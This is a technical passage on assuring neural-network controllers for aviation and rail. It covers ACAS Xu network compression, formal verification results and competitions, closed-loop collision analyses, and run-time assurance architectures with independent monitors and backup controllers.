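ACAS Xu can also advise turns, which need a much larger table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes one with seven inputs: the distance, direction, heading and speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The table scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, and no turn. The full table needed hundreds of gigabytes. After the engineers reduced it, it still had 120 million states and 600 million scores, which took up more than 2 gigabytes.

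Certified aircraft computers are often old, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues estimated that anything under 120 megabytes would fit on existing ones. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes gave a different option from the table's in more than 6% of states, while a 2.4-megabyte neural network did so in 2%.

Training needed a special measure of error, because a small error in a score can change the advice. Suppose the table gives a left turn −10 and a right turn −11, where higher is better. A network that gives them −10.8 and −10.4 is close on both scores but recommends the wrong turn. Julian and colleagues penalised an error more heavily if it lowered the best option's score or raised another's. The network matched 72 to 74% of the table's turns with the ordinary measure and 90 to 94% with the new one.

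The single network took 50 times as long as the table to give an answer. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time until the loss of vertical separation. Only one network has to run for each state, so this approach was slightly faster than the table. The researchers compared the networks with the table in 10 million simulated encounters, counting a near-collision when the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

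| | Table | First 45 networks | Final 45 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | 1.47 | 1.85 | 1.45 |
| Encounters with an alert | 67% | 57% | 65% |
| Encounters with a reversal | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.1% |

The first networks had 25% more near-collisions than the table they had learned from, partly because the table penalized ending an alert too early. This penalty made the scores jump from one state to the next, and the networks blurred the jump because their outputs are continuous. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it back afterwards with a short formula. They also changed the training to reflect adjustments that the system makes to the scores in flight. The final networks did about as well as the table. They had 1% fewer near-collisions, which is too small a difference to show that they are safer.

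Engineers can also check these networks against the table, which gives an exact answer for each of 120 million states. Most trained networks have no such reference. The single large network differed from the table in 2% of these states, about 2.4 million, and a computer can list them all. The table has no exact answers for inputs between its states, so researchers have turned to mathematical proofs about whole ranges of inputs.

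The networks remain experimental, and no authority is known to have approved ACAS X with networks in place of the table. In 2018 Julian and colleagues called neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics "unprecedented". Researchers still use a set of 45 ACAS Xu networks to compare proof methods, as *MUC-G4* (2025) does.

Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center applied part of EASA's proposed process to PYCASX, a similar system that also uses neural networks for compression (*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, 2025). They addressed seven of EASA's objectives. One is a precise description of the conditions in which the network has to work, and theirs is more detailed than earlier attempts for collision avoidance. They acknowledge that their work is not enough for a complete safety argument, and that aviation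 has no finished certification process for AI. They also describe Safety Net, a hybrid that compresses the data with networks and guarantees that the data stay correct.

### What stood in for readable rules

Authorities accepted ACAS Xa's table for a safety function even though nobody can read its hundreds of megabytes of scores as a set of rules, so readable decision rules are not always necessary for approval. Sendai had separate equipment to prevent a collision if its fuzzy program failed, whereas ACAS X is itself the last automatic defence against one.

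In place of readable rules, the developers could offer a stated model, a fixed table and very large-scale simulations. An assessor could question parts of the model, such as the penalty it assigns to an alert or the probability that a pilot reacts late. Because the table's entries are fixed, anyone with the model can recalculate them, and every manufacturer can install the same ones. The simulations used TCAS as a benchmark. It is unclear how much weight the authorities gave to each of the three. The stated model keeps some of the advantage of readable rules, because people can still read what the system is designed to achieve.

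A network trained on the table is based on the same model and can be tested in the same simulations. But it lacks the table's fixed entries, and assessors have no agreed method for checking its behaviour between the listed states. This fits the explanation that methods are missing. The task explanation gets some support from the table, which was approved for the same job as the TCAS rules, but the networks provide no test of it because no authority is known to have refused one. The standard for ACAS Xa allows a manufacturer to implement some requirements differently if there is evidence of equivalent performance and the equipment works properly with other aircraft's systems. In principle, a developer could try to use this provision for a network.

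The collision avoidance system's role as a last resort could also explain its approval. The International Federation of Airworthiness lists that role among the reasons for the system's success. Air traffic control normally keeps aircraft apart, so bad advice becomes dangerous only when aircraft are already close or when the advice sends one towards another.

The comparison is limited mainly because a pilot normally carries out the advice. Kuchar and Drumm note that TCAS is certified only as an advisory system, largely because it cannot take account of terrain, bad weather, aircraft without transponders or instructions from air traffic control. A pilot can catch and refuse some kinds of bad advice, such as a descent towards a mountain, but has little chance of noticing that the system has chosen the wrong direction, because pilots have only a few seconds to respond and often cannot see the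 other aircraft. The FAA also instructs pilots to follow the advice even when it contradicts air traffic control.

An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board to make even that check. If authorities approved an ACAS Xu that used the networks to manoeuvre by itself, that would therefore be much stronger evidence that they accept learned controllers for safety functions.

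## What can be proved about a trained neural controller

Researchers have tested the collision avoidance networks in millions of simulated encounters, but each test shows only what a network does in one situation. In formal verification, a program called a verifier tries to prove that a trained network has a stated property for every input in a given range. If it can't, it may find an input that breaks the property, called a counterexample, or it may run out of time. The verifier works directly on the network's weights, so nobody has to interpret them.

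### Proving a property of the braking network

The two-unit braking network from earlier adds 0.5·ReLU(e) − 0.5·ReLU(e − 2) notches of brake, where e is the predicted overshoot in metres. Suppose the railway requires it to add between 0 and 1 notch for every overshoot from 0 to 3 metres.

The verifier first computes the range of each unit's output. ReLU(e) lies between 0 and 3, and ReLU(e − 2) lies between 0 and 1. These ranges give a lower bound on the command of 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5 and an upper bound of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. The bounds are correct but too wide to prove the property, because they combine values that can't occur together. The first unit outputs 3 only at an overshoot of 3 metres, where the second unit outputs 1, not 0.

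The verifier then splits the problem according to whether the second unit is on or off.

| Overshoot | Second unit | Command | Range of the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 m | Off | 0.5e | 0 to 1 |
| 2 to 3 m | On | 0.5e − 0.5(e − 2) = 1 | 1 |

In each case the command is a linear formula, so its smallest and largest values are at the ends of the interval. The command's true range is 0 to 1, and the property holds for every overshoot up to 3 metres, including values nobody tested.

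The same method detects the faulty network 2·ReLU(e) − 2·ReLU(e − 0.5), which passed two tests with full coverage. Suppose a second requirement allows at most half a notch for overshoots of up to 1 metre. Below half a metre, the network's second unit is off and the command is 2e, which exceeds half a notch when e is above 0.25 metres. A verifier could report 0.4 metres as a counterexample, since the network adds 0.8 notch there.

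Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks, because each extra unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units can have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A verifier can usually skip most of them, because many units can't switch within the range being checked. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete. They showed how to turn any logic puzzle of a standard kind into a network and a property, so that finding a counterexample to the property also solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore give a fast way to solve every such puzzle, and nobody knows of one.

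### From days to seconds

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, searches for a counterexample while temporarily allowing a unit's output to disagree with its input, then repairs the disagreements one by one. It delays splitting a unit into its on and off cases until after five repairs.

The verification method was tested on 45 early networks for ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units. The table lists seven of the ten properties tested.

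| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (low is good) | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 11 hours |
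| If the intruder is near and coming from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample in the one network tested | 11 hours |

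The 35 counterexamples to the second property turned out to be acceptable behavior, and the requirement was at fault. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so a network that has just advised a turn may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The last counterexample was a real error, in which the network's output did not match the table it was trained on. Simulations had already shown this mismatch, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

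Newer verifiers are much faster, partly because they bound each unit with sloping lines instead of fixed numbers. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the technique. In the braking network, the second unit's output is never below e − 2 and, for overshoots up to 3 metres, never above e/3. Substituting these lines gives

command ≤ 0.5e − 0.5(e − 2) = 1

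command ≥ 0.5e − 0.5(e/3) = e/3 ≥ 0

The verifier can prove the property without splitting the range if its bounding lines are tight enough. Otherwise, it divides the range into smaller pieces, where it can draw tighter lines. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual competition between verification tools. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. Three tools solved all 186 problems about the ACAS Xu networks within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. One of them, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45. In 2017 some of these proofs took more than a day, although hardware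 has improved since then as well as the methods.

The table shows some of the winner's results.

| Network | Weights | Inputs | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
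| Photo classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| Photo classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Size alone doesn't decide whether a proof is possible. The problems for the largest network allow only slight changes to a photo, in some cases to a single pixel, which probably leave most units fixed as on or off, while the ACAS Xu problems cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed. The 94% also covers only problems that researchers proposed and the competing teams selected, so it doesn't predict how often a manufacturer would succeed with its own network.

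Verifiers also make mistakes. The winner gave one wrong answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, gave none. An assessor would have to trust the verifier as well as the network, much as the assessors of the Paris Métro software had to trust the tools that checked its proofs. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

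### Why a network with proved properties can still cause a collision

One of the ACAS Xu properties requires a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A network can satisfy this property and still turn too late, or turn back a few seconds later. Whether the aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence of decisions and on how the aircraft move between them. Engineers call the combination of controller and machine the closed loop.

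Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the closed loop was safe. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that obeys every turn command immediately. A real system would face harder conditions, but it should at least be safe in these.

Their method works backwards from the collision:

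1. Round the positions to 500 feet, the speeds to 100 feet per second and the headings to 1.5 degrees before they enter the network. The network then has a limited number of possible inputs, and a computer can simply run it on each one it needs.
2. Divide all possible collisions, meaning aircraft at the same height and within 500 feet of each other, into 1,267,200 small groups.
3. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. Keep only the positions from which the network would have given the command that leads to the collision.
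4. Repeat this second by second. If no earlier positions remain, the aircraft cannot reach that collision. If the trail leads back to aircraft more than 10 nautical miles apart, where the system is not yet active, the rounded system can cause a collision.
5. Replay the encounter with the original network, without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, try again with finer rounding.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks also led to collisions. In one encounter, the aircraft was flying slowly and could not get out of the way of a fast intruder, even though it turned as soon as the intruder came within range. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder behind it when the network turned it back into the intruder's path.

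Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters at equal height under the same assumptions. Each batch of 1.5 million contained about 17 collisions. The aircraft flew no faster than 452 feet per second in any of them, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. When the two aircraft started at different heights, an average batch contained only 0.07 collisions.

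Bak and Tran also used the method to prove the rounded system safe for a narrower speed range, with an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes. But the analysis checks for a collision only once a second, so it could miss one between checks: two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second. A proof for every instant would need an extra margin around that zone.

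These results show that an average over simulated encounters can hide situations in which the system creates the danger. They do not show that the networks are worse than the table they replaced, because Bak and Tran report no such analysis of the table. Even TCAS causes some near-collisions. Bak and Tran also suggest that rounding could help with certification. If engineers installed the rounded version in the aircraft, the network would behave like a large lookup table, with fixed entries that assessors could check, as they could in ACAS X.

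Other verifiers work forwards. They start with a set of possible states, bound the network's commands, bound the states those commands can lead to, and repeat. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four such tools on 12 closed-loop problems. One tool, CORA, proved 14 of the 23 cases it tried, found violations in seven and reached no answer in two. Its successes include:

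- *Cruise control.* A car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front starts to slow down. The network has five layers of 20 units, and the proof took three seconds. It covers starting speeds that vary by less than 1%.
- *A drone with four rotors.* The drone reaches its target height and stays there, within a five-second period. Its state consists of 12 numbers, and the proof took 33 seconds.

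CORA could not prove that a spacecraft would keep to its speed limit for 40 seconds while docking, although the simulations looked stable, because the bounds became too wide. For example, if each step makes the bounds 10% wider than necessary, they are about 45 times as wide as necessary after 40 steps.

The way a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. In one navigation problem, the verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the ordinary way, on single states, but only two seconds for one trained on whole sets of states. It therefore helps to plan for a proof before training the network.

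### Proofs without a time limit

A proof that covers 40 seconds of docking does not apply after that. To cover unlimited time, engineers can prove that a measure V of the distance from the target, called a Lyapunov function, shrinks at every step. They use the same kind of proof for the stability of fuzzy rules. For a neural controller, V can be another neural network.

For a simple example, suppose that each notch the braking network adds moves the predicted stopping point back by 1 metre. The overshoot after each step is then e minus the network's command. Let V be the overshoot. Each step reduces V by 0.5e at overshoots up to 2 metres, and by 1 between 2 and 3 metres. An overshoot of 3 metres therefore becomes 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Proving the reduction for one step is enough to prove it for every later step, because the next overshoot is also within the range the proof covers.

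Li and colleagues show how to do this for larger systems. They combine the controller, a model of the machine and V into a single formula for the change in V, then use a verifier to try to prove that the change is negative throughout a region. The change is almost zero very close to the target, so they allow a small tolerance there. If the proof fails, developers can add the counterexample to the training data and retrain.

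A barrier function is a similar tool for safety limits. It is positive or zero in permitted states and negative in dangerous ones, and the proof shows that no step can take the system from a permitted state to a dangerous one. For a train approaching the end of the track, an engineer could use the distance left minus the distance needed to stop. If the controller never lets this value become negative, the train always has room to stop. When nobody knows a suitable formula, developers can train a network to serve as the barrier function.

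In the 2026 competition, the best tools solved all 80 problems about the stability of the simulated drone and all 12 about learned safety certificates, proving six of the certificates and finding counterexamples to the other six. The machines were simple, with states of two to six numbers, and the certificate networks had at most about 4,000 weights.

As with fuzzy controllers, these proofs are reliable only if the model of the machine is accurate. In the drone problems, the model is a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's motion. If one notch moved the train's stopping point by 5 metres instead of 1, an overshoot of 1 metre would become a stop 1.5 metres short of the mark, and the proof would not apply to that train.

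### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but a computer rounds each result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the next number the format can represent is 100,000,008. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two computers that run the same network but add its terms in a different order can therefore produce slightly different commands.

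Rounding errors can affect both the verifier and the controller. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error in Reluplex and restarted part of the calculation when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this does not guarantee a correct answer. Earlier rounds of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a tolerance, so the judges could in principle have had to accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it. The 2026 competition tightened its rules so that such a counterexample no longer counts against a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that results very close to the boundary can still depend on the computer that runs the network.

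Engineers can deal with much of the rounding problem by proving a stricter limit than they need. If a railway allows at most one notch, they could prove a limit of 0.99 notch in exact arithmetic and show separately that rounding adds less than 0.01. Some tools also account for rounding in their bounds, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. Bak and Tran's method runs the network itself, so it avoids the verifier's side of the problem if the aircraft's computer gives the same results. Rounding makes a proof more laborious, but it is not a good reason to reject verification altogether.

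### No formula for a person on the track

The main objection to relying on proofs is that a proof needs a stated property, and nobody can state one that covers every image of a person on the track.

Researchers usually prove robustness instead, meaning that no small change to the pixels of a photo with a known label alters the network's answer. Even this is difficult. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that classifies 83.5% of a set of small photos correctly. For 66.0% of the photos, alpha-beta-CROWN could prove that the answer stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. Another network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, classified only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. Putting a person in a different coat or in rain changes the image by far more than 8 steps. A network could also be robust to small changes and still consistently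 overlook people in dark clothing.

One alternative is to describe the scene instead of the pixels. In the aircraft taxiing problems, a second network generates a camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. The verifier can then treat the image generator and controller as one network with four inputs, and engineers can state a property in terms of where the aircraft is. The winning tool proved 59 of the 60 properties. However, the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they don't apply to images of a puddle or a fallen branch if the generator can't produce them.

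Researchers have also modelled physical changes. In one set of problems, tools try to prove that a network still recognises an object when the camera moves slightly. The best tools proved 93 of 100 cases, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set, closer to the railway's problem, tests whether an object detector still finds an object after slight changes to the image. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 66 of 72 cases, for a simplified detector and images of 52 by 52 pixels. The calculations are therefore possible for vision networks, but the definition of a person is still missing.

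A more practical reply is to limit what the proof has to cover. Engineers could assume that the camera system locates a person to within 5 metres, and prove that the train stops in time for every error up to that size. The proof would then cover the controller, but the train's safety would still depend on how often the camera system makes a larger error or misses the person completely, which developers would have to establish by testing because it can't be proved mathematically.

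### Which controllers can be proved safe

Proof is most useful for a shutdown function with a few measured inputs. If closing a valve leaves the plant in a safe state, the main requirement is that the network commands the valve to close whenever the pressure is too high. This requirement concerns a single decision, and current tools could prove in seconds that a network the size of those in ACAS Xu meets it. Engineers would still need reliable sensors and a valve that closes in time, as they would with written rules.

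Engineers need a closed-loop proof for a controller that has to keep a machine moving safely. They can now prove stability or a safety limit for unlimited time if a good model of the machine needs only about six numbers. For the four-rotor drone, which needs 12, the available proof covers five seconds and a limited set of starting positions. A proof would be much harder for a damaged aircraft like the one NASA's F-15 network was meant to control, because nobody has a model of every kind of damage. A network that keeps learning in flight would also need a new proof after each change to its weights, unless the proof covered every change the learning could make.

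Readable rules are therefore less of an advantage for small controllers than they once were, because a verifier can prove limits on a network's commands that a reviewer would otherwise have to work out from rules. The explanation that verification methods are missing is now strongest for large networks that interpret images. For those networks, it largely overlaps with the explanation that the task has no complete specification.

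## Whether an independent protection system can contain a learned controller

A controller that nobody can prove safe may still be usable if something else takes over before it does harm. Other equipment handled protection for both the fuzzy program that drove Sendai's trains and the learned controller at the ENEOS plant. But an aircraft can't safely stop or shut down in flight, so its protection system has to be able to fly it.

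### Taking over while there is still time

Lui Sha's Simplex design backs up an advanced controller with a simple, verified one. A monitor lets the advanced controller's next command through only if the machine would stay in the recoverable set, meaning all the states from which the simple controller can still keep it safe. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

Suppose a learned controller is driving a train towards the end of a track at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the simple controller just applies full brakes. With the weakest brakes that Hitachi's engineers allowed for, the train loses 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 20²/2 = 200 metres to stop. But a monitor that waited until 200 metres would act too late. If a second passes before the brakes act, including the wait for the monitor's next check, and the train gains 3 km/h in that second, it will hit the end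 of the track at about 31 km/h. The distance the train really needs is

d = vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

where v is the speed, T the delay, a the greatest possible acceleration and b the weakest braking. Here it comes to 20.4 metres during the delay and 217 metres of braking, so the monitor has to step in at about 237 metres.

The monitor needs the train's position and speed, but it can work without checking whether the network's command is good. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, compares this with sorting a list, where a simple program can check a complicated program's answer. There is often no such check for a control command, so Simplex accepts the command as long as the machine stays recoverable. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, use barrier functions to find the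 recoverable set for machines that have no simple formula for it.

Engineers still have to verify that faults in the advanced controller can't corrupt the rest of the system, and that the simple controller works correctly and on time. Sha's main example of the design in service is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the 747. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. Sha also notes that autopilots certified to level A take steering commands from flight guidance software certified only to level C. Civil authorities have therefore approved designs in which a simpler or better-assured component limits a more complex one, though people wrote the software for both components.

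### Aviation's practice for run-time assurance

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets requirements for it, mainly for drones. It applies to any "complex function", meaning a component that hasn't gone through aviation's usual development assurance. It lists both fuzzy logic and machine learning as examples of what can make a function complex. F3269 treats rules and weights alike when neither has gone through the usual assurance, as the placement explanation would predict.

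The practice adds an input manager, which Sha's basic design lacks. It checks sensor data before the monitor or the backup uses it, for example by rejecting impossible values and comparing measurements that should agree. F3269 also distinguishes two limits. The outer limit is the edge of safety, and the whole arrangement has failed if it is crossed. The backup takes over at the inner limit. For the train, the outer limit is the end of the track and the inner one is the 237 metres.

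Designers also have to work out where the protection applies, because it covers only the conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble and a backup can respond. If a drone's monitor works down to 200 feet but its recovery manoeuvre needs 500, the drone has no protection below 500 feet.

Under this practice, the monitor, switch and backup need assurance to the level that the safety assessment requires, but the manufacturer can revise the complex function after certification with less new work. This appeals to developers of neural networks, who retrain them often. However, ASTM noted in 2021 that no accepted guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with such complex functions.

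### One fault that defeats both

Suppose a learned controller gives one dangerous command every 10,000 hours, and the protection system fails on 5 of every 10,000 demands. If the two fail independently, dangerous commands get through at a rate of

1/10,000 × 5/10,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

or about once in 2,300 years of continuous operation. This would meet aviation's target of 10⁻⁷ for hazardous failures, though not the 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones. It also leaves the developers with much less to demonstrate by testing. They could show with 95% confidence that the controller meets its own rate after about 30,000 representative hours without a dangerous command. Showing 5 × 10⁻⁸ directly would take 60 million hours.

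Now suppose that 1% of the dangerous commands come from a sensor fault that also blinds the protection system. Nothing stops those commands, so they cause

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁶ dangerous events per hour

which is 20 times the rate from independent failures. The table shows the total for several combinations.

| Protection system fails on | Dangerous commands with a shared cause | Dangerous events per hour |
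|---|---|---|
| 5 in 10,000 demands | None | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 in 10,000 demands | 1% | 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 in 100,000 demands | 1% | 1.005 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 in 10,000 demands | 0.05% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Making the protection system ten times more reliable reduces the total by only about 4%. Separating it better from the controller helps far more. But if only 0.05% of dangerous commands share a cause with a protection failure, nobody could measure that share in service, because it is one command in 2,000, and 2,000 dangerous commands would take 20 million hours to occur. Engineers therefore have to use the design to argue that the two systems are independent, by showing that they use different sensors, power supplies and computers.

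*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a NASA report meant to inform the FAA, makes independence a central recommendation. The conditions that make the main controller fail must not disable the monitor or the backup, and the monitor must confirm that its inputs are valid. Canadian nuclear regulation goes further and requires complete separation of a plant's safety systems from its control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*.

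Engineers disagree about whether the learned controller then needs any assurance of its own. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* describes Simplex as a way to use smart controllers without formally verifying or certifying them. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may still contain surprises, and relies on the architecture to keep them from affecting safety. Brat and Pai hold that the usual obligations remain, because the learned controller and the protection system may interact in ways nobody foresaw.

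A simple calculation supports Brat and Pai. If the controller gave a dangerous command every 10 hours instead of every 10,000, even a fully independent protection system that missed only one in 2,000 would let one through every 20,000 hours. With a protection system, the network can meet a lower standard, but someone still has to show how often it will give dangerous commands.

### The limiter on NASA's F-15

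NASA flew a learning network with such protection on its modified F-15. The network had only partial control of the aircraft. It added corrections to the roll, pitch and yaw commands of a conventional controller, and engineers capped the size of its weights. It adjusted those weights up to 80 times a second, but only when the aircraft's response differed from the desired one by more than a set amount, called a dead zone.

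The conventional flight controls ran on four redundant channels, but the network ran on a single processor to keep the system simple. Engineers therefore worried most about a fault that would swing a control surface over quickly and hold it there. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes how the first monitor handled that fault in simulation. The monitor switched the network off when a quantity such as speed, altitude or acceleration passed its limit. In a sudden pitch upwards it acted at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the monitor never acted, because the sideways acceleration stayed just within its limit.

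The engineers built a "floating limiter", which monitors the network's commands instead of the aircraft's response. It places a slowly drifting window around the current command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can move. If the command keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge, where the limiter slows it down and signals the network to stop learning. If the command stays at the edge for a fraction of a second (a tenth of a second in pitch), the conventional controller takes over. In the same pitch test, the limiter held the acceleration to about 2.3 g. The first monitor had intervened too late, like the one that waits until 200 metres from the end of the track.

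Larson and colleagues then tested the limiter throughout the planned manoeuvres. They inserted the false command at half-second intervals, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 simulated runs. They generally didn't fly a test if the simulated loads exceeded 80% of the structure's design limit. With one simulated failure and no limiter, loads on the front of the fuselage exceeded 200% of that limit.

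The flights instead tested whether the network helped the pilots. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, reports tests in which the software froze one half of the horizontal tail in place. Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10.

| Condition | Ratings |
|---|---|
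| No failure, no network | 2 to 3 |
| Frozen tail surface, first attempt | 5 to 6 |
| Frozen tail surface, later attempts | 2 to 4 |
| Frozen tail surface, network on | 2 to 4, but 7 for control in roll on two flights |

The pilots largely learned to cope with the failure themselves, so the network had little left to improve. It often made the aircraft respond better in pitch, but one pilot experienced an oscillation in roll on two of the flights. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation mainly to a single weight, which fed the rolling motion into the pitch control. A second weight could have cancelled the effect, but the network didn't adjust it because the roll errors fell within a dead zone that engineers had added to stop the network from overreacting.

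This diagnosis also shows that engineers can interpret some networks' weights. The F-15's network multiplied a few measured quantities by a few weights, and engineers could change one weight in a model to see how it affected the aircraft.

### Learned pilots and a guard for human ones

The US Air Force Test Pilot School and DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave learned software far more authority on the X-62A, an F-16 rebuilt so that experimental software can fly it. Agents trained by machine learning first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the programme had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, but DARPA said they never needed to during the dogfights.

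Twenty-one flights are too few to show that dangerous commands are rare. Even if no flight had needed an intervention, the true rate could be as high as 13% of flights, at 95% confidence. The X-62A programme does show that a flight-test organisation will let a learned controller fly a fighter close to another aircraft if experienced pilots can take over.

The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) is a guard that protects aircraft from their human pilots' mistakes. It has flown on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. The system predicts the aircraft's path over a stored terrain map and continually calculates an escape manoeuvre that would roll the aircraft upright and pull it up. Just before it would be too late for the manoeuvre to work, an autopilot performs it and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system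 pulled the jet out of its dive. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving at least ten pilots.

ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as its first example of run-time assurance, with the pilot as the "unassured function". Even a licensed pilot may on rare occasions be disoriented or unconscious. The system works the same way whatever the reason the aircraft is heading for the ground, so in principle it could also guard a neural network. But human pilots rarely need it, so its record with them doesn't show how well it would work with a network that needed it more often.

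The four aircraft had very different kinds of permission.

| Aircraft | Main controller | What could take over | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's F-15 | Conventional controller with a learning network | Conventional controller alone | Research flights |
| X-62A | Learned agents | Safety pilots | Research flights |
| F-16 with Auto GCAS | Human pilot | Automatic escape manoeuvre | Regular military service |
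| Boeing 777 | Complex conventional software | Simpler conventional software | Civil type certificate |

Larson and colleagues write that NASA's F-15 had to be "certified for flight test", but this certification only permitted a research programme with one unusual aircraft. No learned controller in the table has a civil certificate.

Official US research doesn't treat this design as a finished route to approval either. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) covers research from 2021 to 2024 that assessed run-time assurance among other methods. It recommends new standards and certification processes for AI, and more research on monitoring systems while they operate.

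### When the monitor needs to see what the network sees

AVSI, a research cooperative of aerospace companies, has asked under what conditions a Simplex monitor cannot work for machine learning. Perception is the clearest case. Auto GCAS can rely on a terrain map and the aircraft's navigation instruments, but no map shows where a person will step onto a railway track. If the monitor also uses a camera and a neural network, the same fog could make both the monitor and the system it checks fail.

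One option is to give the monitor a different sensor and an easier task. A laser scanner can detect a solid object on the track without determining whether it is a person. Trains would sometimes stop unnecessarily for cardboard boxes, and the scanner might still miss someone lying between the rails.

Developers can also check the network's inputs. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, study a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. It has three cameras, each with its own network and a filter that rejects images unlike those the network was built for. The network may still misread an image that passes the filter.

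Using three cameras doesn't make the errors independent. Paul and colleagues chose a network trained on morning, afternoon, night and overcast images. Its squared error at night was still four to six times as large as in the other conditions. If each of the three cameras fed a copy of this network, all three copies would become less accurate at night, and a majority vote would not correct an error they shared.

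### The cost of stepping in early

A cautious monitor reduces performance. At nominal strength, the train's brakes could stop it from 72 km/h in about 172 metres, including the delay. The monitor has to allow for the weakest brakes, so it steps in 65 metres earlier than nominal brakes would require. The problem is worse in complicated machines, where engineers can often calculate only part of the recoverable set and the monitor has to treat every state outside that part as dangerous.

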